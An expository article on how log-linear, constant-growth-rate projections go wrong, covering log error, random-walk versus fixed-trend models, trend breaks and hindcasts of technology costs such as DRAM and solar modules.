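# Forecast errors when exponential trends are projected at a constant growth rate

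## What a log-linear projection assumes

A log-linear projection is a forecast that extends a straight line fitted to the logarithm of a quantity. Forecasters use it for things that grow by a roughly steady multiple each year, such as population, national income, electricity use and, more recently, the computing power used to train AI models. It works equally well for things that shrink by a roughly steady multiple, such as the cost of a technology. The best-known case is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The method requires only a short run of data and no theory of what drives the growth, but it assumes that the growth rate will stay the same. Over ten years, a fairly modest change in that rate can make a forecast wrong by a factor of ten.

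### The log scale and its units

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. On an ordinary chart, it looks nearly flat for years and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. Exponential growth therefore adds the same height each year and appears as a straight line.

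The algebra is short. If a quantity starts at x₀ and multiplies by g each year, then after t years

xₜ = x₀ · gᵗ, and therefore log xₜ = log x₀ + t · log g.

The right-hand side is a line that starts at log x₀ and has slope log g, which is the growth rate. With base-10 logarithms, one unit on the scale is an order of magnitude, a factor of ten.

People state growth rates as slopes, yearly multiples or doubling times. A slope of b orders of magnitude a year corresponds to a yearly multiple of 10 to the power b and a doubling time of 0.301/b years, because 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. A quantity that doubles every six months has a yearly multiple of 2 × 2 = 4 and a slope of 0.602. In ten years it doubles twenty times and grows about a million-fold (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

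| Doubling time | Yearly multiple | Slope (orders of magnitude a year) | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16x | 1.20 | about a trillion-fold |
| 6 months | 4x | 0.60 | about a million-fold |
| 1 year | 2x | 0.30 | 1,024-fold |
| 2 years | 1.41x | 0.15 | 32-fold |
| 5 years | 1.15x | 0.06 | 4-fold |

Halving the doubling time squares the ten-year result: 32 becomes 1,024, and 1,024 becomes about a million.

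Many researchers use natural logarithms, which make every slope about 2.3 times larger than base-10 logarithms do and easy to misread as a yearly percentage change. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), a study of the costs of 53 technologies, gives transistors a slope of −0.50 a year in natural logs, which means their cost falls by about 39% a year, not 50%. The difference is small at slow rates, since a slope of −0.10 means a fall of 9.5% a year.

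### Fitting the line and extending it

Forecasters usually fit the line by least squares. They take the logarithm of each data point and choose the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Because the distances are on the log scale, a point at twice the line's value counts as much as a point at half the line's value.

A simpler method is to average the yearly changes in the logarithm. When the changes are added up, the middle values cancel, so the average is the last logarithm minus the first, divided by the number of years. Farmer and Lafond estimate growth this way and point out that it takes only two data points. An unusual first or last year therefore directly affects the estimate. With least squares, the estimate depends on all the points in the estimation window (the past data the forecaster uses), though points near the ends still affect the slope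 most.

A log-linear forecast can either continue the fitted line or start at the latest observed value and apply the estimated slope from there. If the latest value is well off the line, the two forecasts differ from the first year on.

A log-linear projection gives a logarithm, which the forecaster has to convert back into an ordinary number. If errors on the log scale are symmetric, that number is the median forecast, and the outcome is equally likely to land above or below it. The median is lower than the average outcome. For example, if the true value is equally likely to be half or double the forecast, the average of those two outcomes is 1.25 times the forecast. Farmer and Lafond deliberately forecast the median, partly because it does not require an estimate of how noisy the series is.

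### Three separate assumptions

A log-linear projection makes three assumptions and can go wrong if any of them is false. Considering them separately helps because people often offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

1. The form is exponential. Over the period of the data, the quantity really did grow at a constant rate, give or take some scatter.
2. The forecaster estimated that rate correctly.
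3. The rate will stay the same over the whole period of the forecast.

A series whose growth rate rises slightly each year is not exponential and curves upward on a log chart, but over a short window the curve is hard to tell from a straight line. Farmer and Lafond mention long-run studies of computing that indicate faster-than-exponential improvement, and they suggest that Moore's law may be an approximation that holds for 50 years or less.

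A log-linear projection can miss even when the true growth rate stays constant. With few data points and a lot of scatter, the best-fitting slope may be some way from the true one.

A log-linear projection assumes that the growth rate will stay constant in future years, which is a different claim from saying that past growth was exponential. Even if a quantity has grown exponentially for a decade and a forecaster has measured its rate to three decimal places, its growth can still slow next year.

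### Noise, level shifts and trend breaks

Four invented series illustrate the differences. Each covers years 0 to 8, and the values are base-10 logarithms, so 0 stands for 1, 1 for 10 and 2 for 100. All four start at an underlying rate of 0.30 a year, which means doubling annually.

| Year | Steady | Noise | Level shift | Trend break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
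| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| 6 | 1.80 | 1.90 | 2.30 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 2.10 | 2.00 | 2.60 | 1.65 |
| 8 | 2.40 | 2.50 | 2.90 | 1.80 |
| Slope of the least-squares line | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.225 |
| R² of that line | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.972 |

Noise looks like a zigzag around a fixed line. The points alternate between 0.1 above the line and 0.1 below it on a log10 scale, which makes them about 26% too high and then about 21% too low.

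A level shift is a one-off jump after which growth continues at the old rate. On the log chart it appears as two parallel line segments with a step between them. Here the quantity doubles every year, but in year 5 it also gains an extra half an order of magnitude, roughly a factor of three. The step makes a single line fitted to all nine points steeper, with a slope of 0.38, or 2.4x a year, a rate the series never sustained.

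A trend break is a lasting change in the growth rate, which appears on the chart as two line segments meeting at an angle. In the example, the rate halves after year 4, from 2x a year to 1.41x. The least-squares line grows at 1.68x a year, which is too slow for the first half and too fast for the second. Only the second half is useful for forecasting year 18.

Economists have long distinguished a change in a trend's level from a change in its slope. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, treated the 1929 crash as a change in the level of the trend in American economic series, and the period after 1973 as a change in the slope of the trend in real national product. If a forecaster keeps projecting the old line, a change in level makes the projection wrong by a fixed factor, while a change in slope makes the gap widen every year.

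### Why a high R² does not test the constant rate

R² is the share of the variation in the data that the fitted line accounts for. Charts of exponential growth often include an R² above 0.95 as evidence of a good fit, but the invented series show that a high R² is little assurance that the fitted rate is right. The series with noise and the series with a level shift have the same R² to three decimals, although the fitted rate is right for one and badly wrong for the other. The series whose growth rate halved still has an R² of 0.972. R² stays high because a growing quantity varies a lot on the log scale, and nearly any rising line accounts for most of that variation. In the last series, the bend leaves no point more than 0.17 from the line, while the series as a whole climbs 1.8.

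A more basic problem is that R² depends only on past data. The steady series has a perfect R² of 1, and would keep it whether growth in year 9 doubled, halved or stopped. A model that fits its training data well "will not necessarily forecast well", according to the textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy*.

A good fit is weaker evidence of a trend than it appears. In *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, Nelson and Kang (1983) examined straight-line fits to random walks with no trend, which are running sums of random steps that average zero. The R² was around 0.44 however long the series was, so collecting more data does not help one spot the mistake. The usual statistical tests for a trend were strongly biased towards finding one. The fitting also created artificial wave-like patterns in the deviations from the line, which could easily be mistaken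 for booms and slumps around a real trend.

A log-linear projection is a regression on time. Time does not cause the growth, so the projection assumes that whatever does cause it will continue. *Evaluating the regression model*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, gives an example of a close fit without a causal link. A regression of air passenger numbers in Australia on rice production in Guinea has an R² of 0.958 because both rose over time. According to the chapter, such regressions may produce passable short-term forecasts but generally do not keep working.

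The deviations from the line are more informative than R². In the trend-break series they run negative, then positive, then negative again, and each is close to its neighbour, whereas random noise would vary more from one point to the next. The Durbin–Watson statistic, a standard measure of this pattern, is near 2 when neighbouring errors are unrelated and near 0 when each error resembles the one before. It is 0.51 for the trend-break series. Granger and Newbold (1974) remarked that it would be easy to quote published equations with an R² of 0.997 and a Durbin–Watson statistic of 0.53, and they suspected that many less extreme cases were entirely spurious. Even deviations that show no pattern are evidence only about the past.

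### Two standard models of the scatter

Real data never lie exactly on a line, so a forecaster needs a model of the deviations. Most of the literature uses one of two models, and in both, yₜ is the logarithm of the quantity in year t and μ is the growth rate.

In the trend-stationary model the series scatters around a fixed line:

yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

Here eₜ is this year's deviation, which does not affect the following year. A bad harvest might behave like this if the next crop does not depend on it.

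In the random walk with drift, each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each year the series changes by an average step μ plus a random shock nₜ. Each step starts from the previous value, so the shocks accumulate and the series has no fixed line to return to. Nau, in *Notes on the random walk model*, describes a random walk as a variable that takes a random step away from its previous value in each period. "Drift" means that the average step is not zero.

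Suppose the base-10 logarithm of a series has been growing by 0.30 a year and is now 0.20 above its long-run line. A forecaster using the trend-stationary model expects the excess to disappear, so the logarithm should rise by only 0.10 next year. A forecaster using the random walk expects the usual rise of 0.30 from the present value, so the extra 0.20 is permanent. The two forecasts then grow at the same rate but stay a factor of 1.6 apart, because the first starts from the long-run line and the second from the latest value.

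The models also imply different amounts of uncertainty, because accumulating shocks make errors grow with the length of the forecast. The textbook section *Stochastic and deterministic trends* fits a version of each model to yearly visitor numbers for Australia. Both give growth of 0.17 million people a year, but the range around the forecast is much wider for the model in which shocks accumulate.

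The available data are often too limited for statistical tests to distinguish a random walk from scatter around a fixed trend line. Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk for technology costs because on average it forecasts more accurately, especially over short periods, but they concede that most of their series are much too short for the standard tests to be effective. Perron found that if a series scatters around a line with one break in it, the standard tests cannot reject the random walk however much data there is. Once he allowed for a single break, he could reject the random walk for most of the economic series he examined. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether to treat the 1929 crash as one rare event or as one shock among many.

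For long-range forecasts, the models' shared assumption that μ is constant matters more than their differences. Each shock in the random walk shifts the level permanently by a small amount, while the noise in the trend-stationary model is temporary. *Stochastic and deterministic trends* describes a fixed-line model as implicitly assuming that the slope will not change, and recommends treating the growth estimate from a random walk with drift as a past average that the future need not match. That is sensible advice, but the random walk's central forecast is still a straight line at the old rate. In *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, Clements and Hendry (2000) compare the two models at length but leave out structural breaks, though they note that breaks are probably one of the main causes of forecast failure in practice.

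### Log error and its sign

To score a projection one needs a measure of error that suits multiplicative growth. Log error is the logarithm of the outcome minus the logarithm of the forecast:

log error = log(outcome) − log(forecast)

If the forecast was 1,000 and the outcome was 100, the base-10 log error is 2 − 3 = −1, a miss by one order of magnitude. If the outcome was 10,000, the error is +1. As percentages, these errors are −90% and +900%, which hides that both forecasts were off by a factor of 10. Dividing an error in natural logarithms by about 2.3 converts it to orders of magnitude.

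In the trend-break series, a forecaster in year 8 who starts from the last value, 1.80, and applies the fitted slope of 0.225 for ten years projects 4.05. If growth continues at its new rate of 0.15, the outcome is 3.30. The log error is −0.75, so the forecast is 5.6 times the actual value, even though the fitted line has an R² of 0.972.

The order of subtraction is a convention that varies between sources. Farmer and Lafond, like Clements and Hendry, take outcome minus forecast, while the textbook chapter *Error measures* takes forecast minus outcome. With outcome minus forecast, a negative log error for a growing quantity means that growth fell short of the projection (an overforecast), and a positive one means that growth exceeded it (an underforecast).

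For costs, the sign of the error has the opposite meaning, because progress lowers costs. If a forecaster projects that a solar panel will cost $1 and it costs $2, the log error is +0.30. A positive log error in cost data means that the forecast price was too low, so the forecast overestimated progress.

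## How a wrong growth rate becomes a forecast error

An error in the growth rate compounds every year. Suppose a forecaster assumes that a quantity multiplies by 4 each year, when it actually multiplies by 3. After one year the forecast is 4/3 of the actual value. This ratio is multiplied by another 4/3 each year, so after ten years the forecast is about 18 times the actual value. On a base-10 log scale, the two annual growth rates are 0.602 and 0.477, so the log error (actual minus forecast) is −0.125 after one year and −1.25 after ten.

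The forecaster does not know the true rate, so has to work out the size of the error from a model of the scatter. The random walk with drift is the easier of the two standard models to start with.

### Rate error and accumulated shocks

In a random walk with drift, the logarithm changes over a forecast horizon of τ years by τ times the growth rate μ, plus the sum of τ random shocks. The forecaster has only an estimate of the rate, μ̂, and adds τμ̂ to the latest value. When one subtracts the forecast from the outcome, the latest value cancels:

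log error = τ(μ − μ̂) + sum of the next τ shocks

Farmer and Lafond start from this split and work out how large each part is likely to be. Let K be the standard deviation of one year's shock. The τ future shocks are independent, so their variances add up to τK². The estimate μ̂ is the average of the m yearly changes in the estimation window, each of which contains one past shock, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies the error in μ̂ by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ² to give τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are also independent, so the total variance is K²(τ + τ²/m).

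The forecaster has to estimate K from the same short series. Farmer and Lafond therefore divide each error by the estimated K, which also puts calm and volatile technologies on one scale. The expected square of the result is their normalised mean squared error:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the growth rate perfectly. The τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated rate and shrinks as the estimation window gets longer. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the window, and at longer horizons the second is larger. The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) raises the expected squared error because K is estimated from limited data. It is 2 with five yearly changes and 1.15 with sixteen, and with only three the expected squared error is infinite.

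The square root of the formula gives the size of a typical miss, in units of one year's estimated shock:

| Yearly changes in the window (m) | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Rate and K known exactly | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

More data reduces forecast errors only modestly one year ahead, but at ten years, forecasts based on five yearly changes have errors about twice as large as those based on 33.

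In Farmer and Lafond's data, for example, the natural logarithm of solar module cost falls by 0.10 a year, and a typical yearly shock, K, is 0.15. If K is known, the error of a ten-year forecast based on 33 yearly changes has a standard deviation of 0.54, which is a factor of 1.7 in cost in either direction. With five yearly changes, the standard deviation would be 0.82, or a factor of 2.3.

Two refinements make the intervals wider. Because K is an estimate, the errors follow a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal curve. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations each way under the normal curve, but 2.78 when K is estimated from five yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond also allow part of each shock to carry over into the following year's change. With their carry-over of 0.63 for solar modules, the standard deviation of the ten-year forecast rises from 0.54 to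 0.73 in natural logs, so an error of one standard deviation is now a factor of 2.1. Their hindcasts of technology costs test whether real forecast errors grow as the formula implies.

Some forecasting software leaves out the rate error. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* reports that, for a random walk with drift, the Arima function in a popular R package leaves out the uncertainty in the drift, while the package's rwf function includes it. When the drift is estimated from ten yearly changes and projected ten years ahead, the rate error is half of the total variance, so an interval that omits it is about 30% too narrow.

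### Why a fixed trend line gives narrower intervals

If a forecaster using the trend-stationary model knew the trend line exactly, the only error would be the scatter around it in the target year, so a forecast for year 50 would be as accurate as one for next year. In a random walk, even with a known growth rate, the variance of the forecast error grows in proportion to the forecast horizon.

This difference partly disappears once the forecaster has to estimate the line. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that the forecast variance then grows with the square of the horizon in both models. A small error in the estimated slope moves the forecast further from the truth every year, whether or not shocks accumulate.

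The squared term is much smaller for the fixed line, though. Clements and Hendry give the forecast variance for a line fitted to T years of data as approximately

σ²(1 + 4/T + 12τ/T² + 12τ²/T³)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scatter around the line. The 1 is the scatter in the target year, and everything else comes from uncertainty about the line. The squared term has T³ underneath it, where the random walk has only m. If the points really do scatter around a fixed line, each extra year adds a data point and also lengthens the span over which the forecaster measures the slope, so the slope estimate improves very quickly.

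With ten years of data and a ten-year forecast, the forecast error variance under the fixed-line model is 3.8σ². A forecaster who fits a random walk to the same data gets 40σ². Each year-to-year change includes the scatter of two years, so its variance K² is 2σ², and the random-walk formula gives 20K². The random-walk interval is therefore more than three times as wide as the fixed-line interval.

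The narrow interval is correct only if the series returns to its trend line after a shock. If shocks accumulate, the usual formulas understate the standard error of the slope by a factor of roughly √T. Clements and Hendry checked this by simulating random walks that grew by 2.5% a period, with shocks of 5%, for T = 100 periods. When they fitted straight lines, the reported standard error of the growth rate averaged 0.043 percentage points, but the estimates varied by 0.51 points from one simulated series to the next, about twelve times as much.

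The estimated slopes were not much worse than those from the correct model, which varied by 0.47 points. Mistakenly choosing a fixed line therefore adds only limited error to a long-range central forecast. The main problem is that the forecast interval is too narrow, which makes a rough estimate look precise.

When Clements and Hendry did the opposite and fitted random walks to series that scattered around a fixed line, the reported standard error was about ten times too large. In a real-world example, they used data from 1870 to 1993 to forecast British national income 25, 50, 75 and 100 years ahead. The 95% intervals from the fixed line were generally too narrow, and those from the random walk were too wide, so this example falls between the two cases.

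Some broader evidence also favours the random walk. *Deflating macroeconomics?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the abstract of a study that compared six forecasting models on long-run annual data for ten macroeconomic variables in many countries. For variables whose shocks plausibly accumulate, the random walk's forecast ranges were reasonably well calibrated at both 10 and 25 years, meaning outcomes fell inside them about as often as they should. With a short series, the random walk's wider interval is safer, because the fixed-line interval depends on an assumption that the data usually cannot confirm.

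### When the growth rate itself changes

Because both models hold μ constant, their intervals allow for a badly measured rate but not for a rate that changes after the forecast.

The simplest change is a single trend break. Suppose the forecaster has the current rate exactly right, and b years after the forecast the rate changes by δ and stays there. The forecast is accurate until year b. After that, the outcome moves away from it by δ each year, so at a forecast horizon of τ years

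log error = δ(τ − b)

The error depends on how much the growth rate changes and how many years pass between the change and the year being forecast. If growth falls from 4x to 2x a year, δ is −0.301. A ten-year forecast is 4 times too high if the change comes after year 8, 64 times too high if it comes after year 4, and 1,024 times too high if it comes immediately.

A change in growth rate before the forecast can cause a larger error than one that comes later. Suppose growth fell from 4x to 2x a year two years ago, and the forecaster averages the last eight yearly changes. Six of those changes were 4x, so the estimated rate is 3.4x a year. If growth continues at 2x, the ten-year forecast will be 181 times too high, compared with 64 times if the same fall came four years after the forecast.

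The standard intervals are too narrow to cover errors like these. If a series grows 4x a year with a typical yearly shock of 0.10 in base-10 logarithms, growth in most years falls between 3.2x and 5x. For a random walk estimated from eight yearly changes, the 95% interval ten years ahead runs from one-thirteenth of the central forecast to 13 times it. If growth falls to 2x a year after year 4, the outcome is well below that interval.

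Growth rates may also change a little every year instead of just once. The standard model for this is the local linear trend, which the documentation for SAS's *SSM Procedure* describes as a trend whose slope follows a random walk. If the slope never changes and the level has no shocks of its own, the model reduces to the fixed straight line.

The error from a drifting rate follows directly from the formula for a single break, because each year's change in the rate is a small break. Call the standard deviation of that yearly change q. A change in the first year of the forecast affects growth in all τ years, so it contributes τ times its own size to the log error. A change in the second year contributes τ − 1 times its size, and so on down to the final year, which contributes just once. If the changes are independent, their variances add:

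variance = q²(1² + 2² + … + τ²) = q² × τ(τ + 1)(2τ + 1)/6

For long forecasts, this sum is close to q²τ³/3. At ten years the exact sum is 385q², and the approximation gives 333q². Farmer and Lafond remark that one can easily construct plausible processes with a varying growth rate in which the mean squared error grows faster than τ².

The table compares the three patterns of growth. Each row starts from the same typical log error in year 1, and the entries show how many times larger the error is in later years.

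| Source of error | Variance grows as | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated shocks, rate known | τ | 1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Constant error in the rate | τ² | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Rate that drifts randomly | about τ³/3 | 1 | 7.4 | 19.6 |

Suppose the typical error in year 1 is 0.05 orders of magnitude, or 12%, whether it comes from accumulating shocks, a constant error in the growth rate or a drifting growth rate. A forecaster could hardly tell the three apart at first. After ten years, the forecast would typically be off by a factor of 1.4 from accumulated shocks, 3.2 from a constant rate error and 9.6 from a drifting rate. Even a modest drift of 0.05 orders of magnitude a year is enough for this. It would typically move a growth rate of 4x a year to about 3.6x or 4.5x after one year, and to about 2.8x or 5.8x after ten.

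A drifting rate also makes old data less useful. A long estimation window averages out more of the shocks, but the average reflects growth as it was years ago. Adding older data therefore eventually makes the forecast worse, whereas it would always help if the rate were constant.

Most real series probably have a growth rate somewhere between constant and wandering without limit. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, construct forecast ranges for average growth over 10 to 75 years without assuming either extreme. Their method allows for mean growth that wanders and for growth that returns slowly to an average. This is reasonable when the data are not enough to tell which applies, although it still requires some assumption about how far the future can differ from the past.

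### One example in both directions

Suppose two quantities both start at 1. One grows 4x a year for four years and then slows to 2x a year. The other grows 2x a year for four years and then speeds up to 4x a year. In each case, the forecaster knows the initial rate exactly and projects it forward.

| Year | Forecast at 4x | Outcome if growth falls to 2x | Forecast at 2x | Outcome if growth rises to 4x |
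|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 16 | 16 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 2,048 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 16,384 | 1,024 | 65,536 |
| 16 | about 4.3 billion | 1,048,576 | 65,536 | about 268 million |

After the slowdown, the ten-year forecast of 1,048,576 is 64 times the outcome of 16,384. After the speed-up, the forecast of 1,024 is 1/64 of the outcome of 65,536. The log errors are −1.81 and +1.81, respectively. The formula gives the same size of error, since the actual rate differed from the forecast rate by 0.301 for six years, and 6 × 0.301 = 1.81.

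The errors in the dates differ in size. The slowing quantity was forecast to reach 1,048,576 in year 10 but gets there in year 16, six years late. The accelerating quantity was forecast to reach 1,024 in year 10 but gets there in year 7, three years early.

### Why equal log errors give unequal errors in dates

Forecasters often want a date rather than a level, such as the year when solar power will become cheaper than coal or an AI system will be able to do a certain job. Dividing the error in level by the quantity's actual growth rate gives the error in time. In year 10, the slow quantity is 1.81 orders of magnitude below its forecast and the fast one is 1.81 above. The slow one grows by 0.301 orders of magnitude a year, so it will reach its forecast level six years late. The fast one grows by 0.602 a year, so it reached its forecast level three years early.

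For a single break, the general formula is

error in date = (τ − b) × (old slope / new slope − 1)

A positive result means that the quantity arrives late. The quantity can be early by at most τ − b years, because it cannot reach the level before the break, however fast it grows afterward. There is no limit on how late it can be. In the example, if the slope rose to eight times its old value after year 4, the quantity would reach the level about five years early. If the slope fell to an eighth of its old value, the quantity would arrive 42 years late, and if growth stopped, it would never arrive.

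When the growth rate is constant but unknown, error bars on a forecast date should be longer on the late side, even if the uncertainty about the rate is symmetric. Suppose a quantity has to grow a million-fold and might grow 2x, 4x or 8x a year. Those rates are equally spaced on a log scale, but they imply times of about 20, 10 and 6.6 years. Compared with the middle rate, the slow rate delays the date by about 10 years, while the fast rate brings it forward by only about 3.

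### Mean and median forecasts

Levels are skewed in the other direction. Suppose the same three rates of 2x, 4x and 8x a year are equally likely. After ten years, the quantity will have grown about a thousandfold, a millionfold or a billionfold. The median is a millionfold, but the mean is about 358 million-fold, some 340 times higher, almost entirely because of the fastest case. Reaching the mean would take constant growth of 7.2x a year, close to the top of the range.

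When the natural-log error is normally distributed with variance V, the mean outcome is the median multiplied by exp(V/2). In the random walk, V includes the τ²/m term from uncertainty about the growth rate, which has a small effect over a year or two but eventually makes up most of V. Farago and Hjalmarsson (2021) found in *Long-Horizon Stock Returns Are Positively Skewed* that compounding strongly skews stock returns beyond about five years and makes the mean a poor guide to a typical long-run outcome.

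When costs are falling, the mean forecast can be absurd. If the rate for the solar figures is estimated from only five yearly changes, the median forecast falls by about 10% a year indefinitely, while the mean forecast falls for about twenty years and then starts to rise. This happens because the small chance that costs are really going up has a growing effect on the mean. Farmer and Lafond mention this divergence as one of the problems with forecasting the mean.

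The mean also depends heavily on how the forecaster calculates it. In *Optimal Estimation of the Risk Premium for the Long Run*, Jacquier, Kane and Marcus (2004) considered an investor forecasting the value of $1 in shares after 40 years. They assumed an average log return of 10% a year, estimated from 75 years of data, and yearly volatility of 20%. Compounding the average log return gives the median forecast, about $55. The usual estimate of the mean, which adds an allowance for volatility, gives $120.

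The $120 estimate is biased upwards. Investors are as likely to overestimate the average return as to underestimate it by the same amount, but after compounding, the overestimates add more dollars than the underestimates take away. Jacquier and colleagues show that the estimate is too high on average by a factor of exp(σ²H²/2T), where σ is the yearly volatility, H is the number of years ahead and T is the number of years of data. Removing the bias lowers the forecast to about $80. The estimator with the smallest mean squared error gives an even lower forecast, which over 40 years falls below the median forecast.

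A Bayesian investor would adjust the forecast upward instead. If she treats the average return as uncertain and averages over its possible values, with no prior view about which is most likely, the mean of her forecast is about $186. This is what $1 will be worth on average given her uncertainty, whereas the $80 forecast comes from a rule designed to be right on average over many repetitions. Both calculations are legitimate, use the same data and give a median of $55.

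The Bayesian mean can also be very sensitive to the prior assumptions. Koop, Osiewalski and Steel found in *Bayesian Long-Run Prediction in Time Series Models* that prior assumptions with little effect on the estimated parameters can greatly change the forecasts. With one well-known prior, even the one-period-ahead forecast has no finite mean.

For most purposes, a forecaster should report the median and a range. The median is robust to these choices, and a median forecast of a level also gives a median forecast of a date. If a steadily growing quantity has an even chance of passing a million by year 10, then year 10 is also the median date for reaching a million. The mean does not convert this way, and the mean date is infinite if there is any chance that growth will stop for good before the quantity reaches the target.

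The mean is still the right number for someone whose gains or losses are proportional to the level, such as a pension fund estimating its average future wealth, but it is hard to estimate well. With 60 years of data and a 40-year forecast, Jacquier and colleagues found that the usual estimate of the mean had a typical error of nearly 2.5 times the true value. Compounding the average log growth rate, which gives the median forecast, was much more accurate even as an estimate of the mean. A forecaster who needs the mean should publish the median next to it and state how much of the gap between them comes from uncertainty about the growth rate.

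## How constant-rate forecasts of technology costs have performed

If a growth rate never changes, the random-walk formula gives the expected size of forecast errors at each horizon. Farmer and Lafond compared these expected errors with the errors of actual forecasts, which they made from the cost records of dozens of technologies. For each past year, they forecast the costs in the following years using only the data up to that year.

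### The hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, mostly from the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators at the Santa Fe Institute compiled from published studies. The collection includes transistors, solar modules, beer, milk and many industrial chemicals. Farmer and Lafond were interested in technologies that improve, so they kept only the 53 whose average yearly fall in cost was statistically significant at the 10% level.

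The forecasts for each technology started from the latest cost and extended the average of the five latest yearly changes in log cost. They were scored against every later year on record. Repeating this from each successive year produced 8,212 hindcasts, of which 6,391 looked 20 years ahead or less. Each error was divided by the technology's estimated yearly shock, K, and the results were pooled.

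The pooled errors in Farmer and Lafond's study grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as a plain random walk implies. They closed the gap by adding autocorrelation, the carry-over of shocks from one year to the next. A carry-over (θ) of 0.63 reproduced the errors at nearly every horizon from 1 to 20 years, along with the shape of their distribution.

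However, Farmer and Lafond chose a carry-over of θ = 0.63 because it matched the forecast errors. When they estimated θ directly from the cost series, the average was about 0.25, and a statistical test rejected the error distribution that this value implies. The fit is still impressive because a single value of θ works at 20 forecast horizons, and no value would work if the formula had the wrong growth rate for the errors. But the formula gets only the growth of the errors right without adjustment, and θ has to be fitted to get their size right.

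The forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to be somewhat higher than forecast, so progress was a little slower than a constant rate implied. Farmer and Lafond caution that they had far less data for those longer forecasts.

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation methods, describes a contrasting result from energy. A 2021 comparison covered forecasts for six energy technologies, some from experts and some from cost trends, and all the methods tended to predict slower cost falls than occurred. Forecasts of technology costs therefore show no consistent direction of error.

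### How large an ordinary miss is

DRAM, the working memory in computers, illustrates the pooled results for a single fast-moving technology. In Farmer and Lafond's table, the natural log of its cost falls by 0.45 a year, which means the cost itself falls by about 36%, and the typical yearly shock K is 0.38. For a forecaster with 16 yearly changes to work from, the central forecast is that memory will cost about one-ninetieth of today's price in ten years.

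Without carry-over, and treating K as known, the variance of the error is

0.38² × (10 + 10²/16) = 0.38² × 16.25 = 2.35

The standard error is the square root, 1.53, which is a factor of 4.6 in cost. To allow for carry-over, Farmer and Lafond replace τ + τ²/m with

[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

With θ = 0.63 this raises the 16.25 to 29.1. The standard error becomes 2.05, or a factor of 7.8.

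A typical forecast error is therefore nearly a factor of ten. The price of memory could fall to anywhere between one-twelfth and one seven-hundredth of today's level and still be within one standard error of the forecast. A 95% interval, which also accounts for uncertainty in the estimate of K, runs from a fall of 12% to a fall by a factor of about 7,000.

Polyvinyl chloride, a common plastic, is much easier to forecast. Its rate is −0.07 and its K is 0.06, so the same calculation forecasts that its cost will halve, with a standard error of a factor of 1.4. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly log fall in cost. They had no prior reason to expect this. One explanation they suggest is that investment in technology involves a trade-off between risk and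 return. The pooled results hide the pattern because dividing errors by K treats a factor of 7.8 for DRAM as equal to a factor of 1.4 for polyvinyl chloride.

### Forecasts from cumulative production

A constant-rate forecast treats cost as a function of time alone. The main alternative is Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. It is named after Theodore Wright, who published a study of aircraft costs in 1936. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. If Wright's law gave much better forecasts, a constant growth rate would look like a poor assumption.

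Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. Wright's law forecast best, and the constant rate did only slightly worse, mainly on longer forecasts. A formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

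The economist Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why the two laws should agree. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, and log cost changes by ω for each unit of log production, then log cost changes by a constant ωr a year. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, added that cumulative production is smoother than yearly production because it sums many years of output. For polyvinyl chloride, the standard deviation of growth was 0.136 for yearly production and 0.024 for cumulative production. When cumulative production grows this steadily, its effect on costs is hard to distinguish from the effect of time.

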